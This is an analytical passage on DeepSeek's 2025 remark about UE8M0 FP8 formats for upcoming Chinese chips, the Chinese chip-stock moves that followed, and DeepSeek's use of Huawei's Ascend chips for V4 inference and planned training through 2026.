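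It is easier to set a limit on how much of the longer rally the remark could explain. *Cambricon's Shares Jump After Chinese AI Chip Firm Posts Record First-Half Profit* (Xu, 2025) reports that Cambricon's shares gained 135% between 24 July and 27 August, which implies a price of about 584 yuan on 24 July.

| Period | Cambricon's gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July to 21 August | about 452 yuan | 56% |
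| 22 August | about 207 yuan | 26% |
| 25 August | about 142 yuan | 18% |

Even if DeepSeek's comment caused all of the rise on Friday and Monday, more than half of Cambricon's gain came before the comment. By contrast, more than half of Hygon's gain of nearly 40% between early June and the close on 22 August came on the last day.

The remark probably caused some of the rise on 22 August, but how much is unknown. The H20 report would probably have lifted the same shares without the remark, though perhaps by less.

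### How brokers and Trivium read the comment

Chinese brokers treated the comment as a sign that the country's AI companies and chipmakers were now designing their products together. Cinda Securities wrote that Chinese AI was "entering a stage of software-hardware collaboration", according to Cao in *DeepSeek’s V3.1 model emerges as ‘key pillar’ for China’s chip self-sufficiency*. Huatai Securities expected significant results from combining mainland software with mainland chips, and Haitong Securities called V3.1's data format "a key pillar" of an independent AI industry. Haitong published its note on Sunday 24 August and Huatai the following Tuesday, so neither note could have caused Friday's rise. Brokers also earn money when clients trade, which gives them a reason to prefer an exciting explanation.

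On Saturday 23 August, Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, wrote in *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025) that markets "appear to have misunderstood" the comment. In its headline, Trivium treats the comment as encouragement for chipmakers to support FP8, which is much smaller news than a breakthrough in the chips themselves.

Trivium's reading fits the technical record better than the brokers' does. Nvidia's chips already supported the format, and some of the enthusiasm was based on the mistaken 75% figure for memory savings. The brokers were partly right about collaboration, however, since DeepSeek probably knew something about the coming chips.

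DeepSeek had not named Cambricon or promised to buy anything from it. Cambricon had shipped just over 10,000 AI chips in 2024, compared with 300,000 to 400,000 from Huawei, according to Smith. Analysts doubted that Cambricon could make enough chips in 2025 to supply even one large customer, and supporting another number format would not help it make more.

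## DeepSeek and Chinese chips from September 2025 to December 2026

On 18 September 2025, four weeks after DeepSeek's comment, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu announced in a keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, that the company's coming Ascend 950 chip would support FP8, MXFP8 and MXFP4, a 4-bit microscaling format. MXFP8 by definition uses UE8M0 scale factors, which DeepSeek had mentioned in its comment, so a chip with native MXFP8 support must be able to apply them.

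### Which chips DeepSeek meant

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The table combines Xu's plans with specifications from Tom's Hardware.

| Chip | Planned release | Intended use | Memory bandwidth | 8-bit and 4-bit formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | already on sale in 2025 | training and inference | 3.2 TB/s | INT8 |
| Ascend 950PR | first quarter of 2026 | prefill | 1.6 TB/s | FP8, MXFP8, HiF8, MXFP4 |
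| Ascend 950DT | fourth quarter of 2026 | decode and training | 4.0 TB/s | FP8, MXFP8, HiF8, MXFP4 |

Prefill is the stage of inference when a model reads the user's input, and decode is the stage when it writes the answer one token at a time. HiF8 is Huawei's own 8-bit format.

Huawei and DeepSeek had plenty of contact before the comment. Xu said that Huawei's cloud business had worked around the clock to support DeepSeek's growing traffic, and that customers had raised many problems with Ascend after DeepSeek published its models. UE8M0 also suits Huawei's circuits. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), which favors a different 4-bit format, acknowledges that power-of-two scale factors suit Ascend, but it does not measure any savings in chip area or power.

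The best evidence comes from DeepSeek's release of inference software for Ascend in December 2026, fifteen months after the comment. 叶 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* that DeepSeek presented Ascend as the leading example of a "new generation" of domestic computing power, which is close to the 2025 wording. The software runs on the Ascend 950 and on Nvidia's SM100 design, according to Chu (2026) in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. SM100 is Blackwell, so both chips support UE8M0 natively.

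DeepSeek therefore very probably meant the Ascend 950. It may also have meant other chips, since Chinese nouns do not show whether they are singular or plural, and "upcoming" more naturally suggests a chip closer to release than the Ascend 950, which was at least four months away.

The evidence for the other candidates is weaker. The FP8 chips that Geopolitechs credited to Cambricon and Moore Threads already existed, so they were not "upcoming", and like Nvidia's Hopper they may not have been able to apply UE8M0 scale factors. Cambricon later adapted its software to run DeepSeek's V4, which uses UE8M0, but software can convert the scale factors to FP32 first, so this doesn't show whether Cambricon's circuits can apply them directly. Hygon's main connection to the comment is its 20% share rise, which is evidence of what investors believed. MetaX is a candidate mainly because it is also a Chinese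 accelerator designer.

### V4 on Chinese chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion.

Hours after DeepSeek-V4's release, Huawei said in a livestream that it had adapted both Ascend 950 chips to the model, Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. By Huawei's schedule, the 950DT was about half a year from release. Cambricon announced support for both versions of the model on the same day and published its code, according to Machine Heart's *Cambricon Achieves Day‑0 Native Support for DeepSeek‑V4, Uniting Two Chinese AI Leaders*.

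TrendForce, a market research firm, called this the first time Chinese chipmakers had collectively supported a DeepSeek-class model on its release day, which it said only Nvidia had been able to do before. But SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, found that Nvidia's own inference software worked poorly with V4, and its analysts had to repair part of the code.

Release-day support means that a chipmaker got the model to run, not that DeepSeek used the chip or that the chip was fast. Older Ascend servers could also run V4-Flash, but from a converted copy with 8-bit parameters and activations, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*.

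V4 relies on UE8M0 more heavily than V3.1 did. DeepSeek stores the parameters of V4's experts (its sub-networks) in MXFP4, with one UE8M0 scale factor for each block of 32 values. NVIDIA (2026) confirms this in the documentation for its own conversion of V4-Flash. Each block takes up 136 bits, about half as much as in MXFP8. With an FP32 scale factor it would take up 160 bits, so UE8M0 saves 15%, compared with 8% for a block of FP8 values.

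During post-training, DeepSeek rounded these parameters to 4 bits so that the model would adapt to the loss of precision. It then expanded them to FP8 for the arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes this expansion as lossless. Each FP8 block of 128 by 128 values covers 512 smaller MXFP4 blocks, each with its own scale factor. Because the scale factors are powers of two, the software can move the differences between them into the FP8 values' exponents, as long as the largest and smallest factors in the block are not too far apart. DeepSeek checked that V4's parameters meet this condition, and could then reuse its FP8 training software unchanged.

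DeepSeek again chose a format partly for future hardware. It noted that existing chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8, but that a future chip could multiply FP4 by FP8 a third more efficiently.

### What trained V4

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. Most of the evidence suggests that it used Nvidia hardware. The training system builds on the one DeepSeek developed for V3, which ran on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek also replaced Nvidia's standard matrix library throughout with DeepGEMM, its own library for Nvidia chips, partly so that pre-training, post-training and inference would give bitwise identical results.

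The report mentions Ascend in connection with one component, a program that performs calculations for some experts while it is still sending data to others. DeepSeek tested the program on Nvidia and Ascend chips, and it was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version in general inference work. DeepSeek published the version written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. The test shows that DeepSeek's engineers were writing serious code for Ascend by early 2026, but it is not evidence that they trained V4 on Ascend chips.

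### Post-training on the Ascend 910C

The clearest case of training a DeepSeek model on Chinese chips comes from a team outside DeepSeek. On 5 June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team from Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other Shenzhen research bodies had completed post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

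Post-training adjusts a finished base model so that it follows instructions or performs better at particular tasks. This team did "full-parameter" post-training, which updates all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters, so the chips had to hold them all along with the extra data that training requires. That is much harder than inference but still far short of training a model from scratch.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which the institute published in July, very probably describes the same project. The engineers began with publicly available training software, which used 11.67% of the chips' theoretical computing power. They raised this to 34.22% by reorganizing how the chips shared the work and rewriting the slowest programs. They trained the model in operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and logistics, and raised its average score on four tests from 70.16% to 77.33%.

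At the start, communication between chips took up 52.2% of the total running time of the chips' programs. Only 14.5% of that communication time went on sending tokens to experts, and most of the rest went on combining partial results, exchanging gradients and passing data from one stage of the model to the next.

These measurements help judge how well the Ascend 950 might perform. DeepSeek's V4 report gives a rule for how fast a chip's connections need to be. For every token sent to an expert in V4-Pro, a chip performs 6*hd* operations and transfers 3*h* bytes, where *h* and *d* are dimensions of the expert's matrices. The ratio is 2*d*, or 6,144 operations per byte. If a chip's computing speed divided by its connection bandwidth is below 6,144, it can finish each transfer while calculating. Huawei's figures for the Ascend 950 are 10¹⁵ FP8 operations and 2 × 10¹² bytes per second, which gives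 a ratio of 500.

On paper, expert traffic should not slow the Ascend 950 down. But DeepSeek's rule covers only that traffic, and the Shenzhen engineers found that other kinds took up most of the communication time in training. The specifications also don't show whether the chip is stable enough to run for two months without trouble. Crashes and slow connections had reportedly ended DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Ascend.

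### Reported plans for training

From July 2026 a series of reports described DeepSeek's plans for its future hardware, nearly all of them from unnamed sources.

Reuters reported in July that DeepSeek was developing its own chip. According to Sohail's (2026) summary of the report in *DeepSeek Looks To Sidestep Huawei As It Begins In-House AI Chip Journey*, the chip would be for inference only, the project was at an early stage, and DeepSeek had been quietly hiring chip designers. Sohail also writes that DeepSeek's models are trained and run on both Huawei and Nvidia chips, but does not say which are used for which task.

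In September, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority. Liang expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. That timing matches Huawei's schedule for the 950DT.

The next month, Hess (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* that DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei to influence the design of Huawei's future chips. If so, the two companies had developed the relationship that Chinese brokers had claimed to see in August 2025. But the report concerns chips later than the Ascend 950 and does not show that DeepSeek helped design that chip.

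On 3 November STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial news service, reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) repeats this and adds that DeepSeek had until then used Ascend mainly for inference. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the Ascend 950 as the main training chip and 2027 as the possible date for full training. The two articles appeared on the same day and are probably based on the same report.

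These accounts agree with one another and with Huawei's schedule, so DeepSeek probably intends to train on Ascend. But it reportedly intended to train R2 on Ascend too.

### DeepInfer and the December 2026 share rise

DeepSeek's use of Ascend for inference is much better documented. On 20 October 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for users, with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December, it added the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend in its live service (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

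DeepSeek also published measurements from that service, which runs on groups of 128 Ascend 950DT cards. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) reproduces DeepSeek's comparison with an unnamed rival. The throughput figures are presumably in tokens per second.

| Measure | Ascend | Rival | Rival's figure as a multiple of Ascend's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill throughput per card | 26,030 | 77,740 | 3.0 |
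| Decode throughput per card | 7,409 | 17,840 | 2.4 |
| Median delay before the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 0.7 |
| Revenue per card per hour, at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 2.7 |

The rival is probably a Blackwell chip, since the published DeepInfer supports no other Nvidia design. DeepSeek described its results on Ascend as among the best in the world for delay and cost. The table supports the claim about delay, where most users would not notice the difference. It is incomplete on cost because it gives revenue rather than profit. An Ascend card would be the better buy only if it cost less than about 37% as much to own and run as the rival card, and DeepSeek's figures don't include the cost of either.

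The short delay is also due in large part to software. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed 97.2% of its input tokens and cached the results, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. DeepSeek has not fully published its distributed cache, according to Zhong Xinlong, a researcher interviewed in *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). Another company running the published code on the same cards could therefore get slower answers.

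The announcement came on a Tuesday evening, after the market had closed. On Wednesday several shares that investors associate with Huawei rose by the daily limit, including Shijiazhuang Changshan Beiming, Talkweb, Shenzhen Huaqiang and Embedway. Chu, writing in the state-run Global Times, attributed the rise to DeepSeek.

Changshan Beiming and Talkweb, though, had also hit the limit on each of the four trading days before the announcement. As in August 2025, DeepSeek's news arrived during a rally. But in 2026 investors had working code and measurements from a live service, rather than one sentence about chips that were not yet on sale.

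### Production and policy

Chips that DeepSeek can use are only helpful if Huawei can make enough of them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025. This is twice the target Epoch AI cited, so estimates of Huawei's output call for some caution.

Many of those chips depended on foreign parts. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (the silicon pieces that do the computing) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of export controls. A large share of the Ascend dies that SMIC made in China did not work. Patel and colleagues still expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025, because even a small part of its advanced production would supply more than a million dies a year.

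Patel and colleagues considered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the real bottleneck. HBM is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data, and an Ascend 910C needs about eight stacks. China had stockpiled 13 million foreign stacks, 7 million of which Samsung shipped in the month between when the US announced controls in December 2024 and when it enforced them. They expected this stock to run out around the end of 2025. They forecast that China's main memory maker, CXMT, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Without the shortage, they thought Huawei could make over 5 million chips.

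Ten days after that forecast, Huawei announced that the Ascend 950 would use HBM of its own design. Xu did not say how much of this memory Huawei could produce. DeepSeek's live service shows that 950DT cards with the memory exist, but the published measurements would have required only a few groups of 128 cards. Xu also repeated an earlier warning that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time".

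Chinese policy reflected the same shortage. Officials had been pressing companies since the summer of 2025 to choose domestic chips over the H20. Zhang and Jia (2025), in *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China*, described Huawei's plans as a challenge to Nvidia at a time when Nvidia was under mounting pressure. But China still needed foreign HBM to build its own accelerators, and according to Patel and colleagues, it asked for looser controls on HBM in trade talks with Washington.

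An analyst told Chu that US restrictions on advanced chips were still pushing Chinese companies toward domestic ones in December 2026. A November 2026 US rule added to the pressure by targeting remote access, which had let Chinese companies use advanced chips they could not import.

### Whether Chinese labs are leaving Nvidia

There is good evidence that DeepSeek's inference shifted toward Chinese chips. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that Western hardware still produced most of DeepSeek's tokens. By December 2026 DeepSeek was running one of its main models for large numbers of users on Ascend, and several Chinese chipmakers had supported V4 from its first day. More competitors may follow. Biren, another Chinese chip designer, told Chu that customers were testing one of its chips, which it said matched the performance of Nvidia's H200. DeepSeek's published figures are per card,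 so they do not show how much of its total traffic had moved.

The argument that Chinese labs still depend on Nvidia is mainly about training. The Shenzhen team began its work on V4-Pro with a model that DeepSeek had probably trained on Nvidia chips, and V5 on Ascend was still a plan. Liang reportedly told investors in November that Huawei's technology was about two years behind, according to HardverFokusz.hu, and in DeepSeek's own comparison the rival card did two to three times as much work. A company can make up for slower cards in inference by buying more of them, but in training the extra cards also add communication and points of failure.

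Moving inference to Ascend could even help DeepSeek keep training on Nvidia chips. Zhong told 科技日报 that each service a company moves to domestic hardware could free some of its high-end chips to develop its next model.
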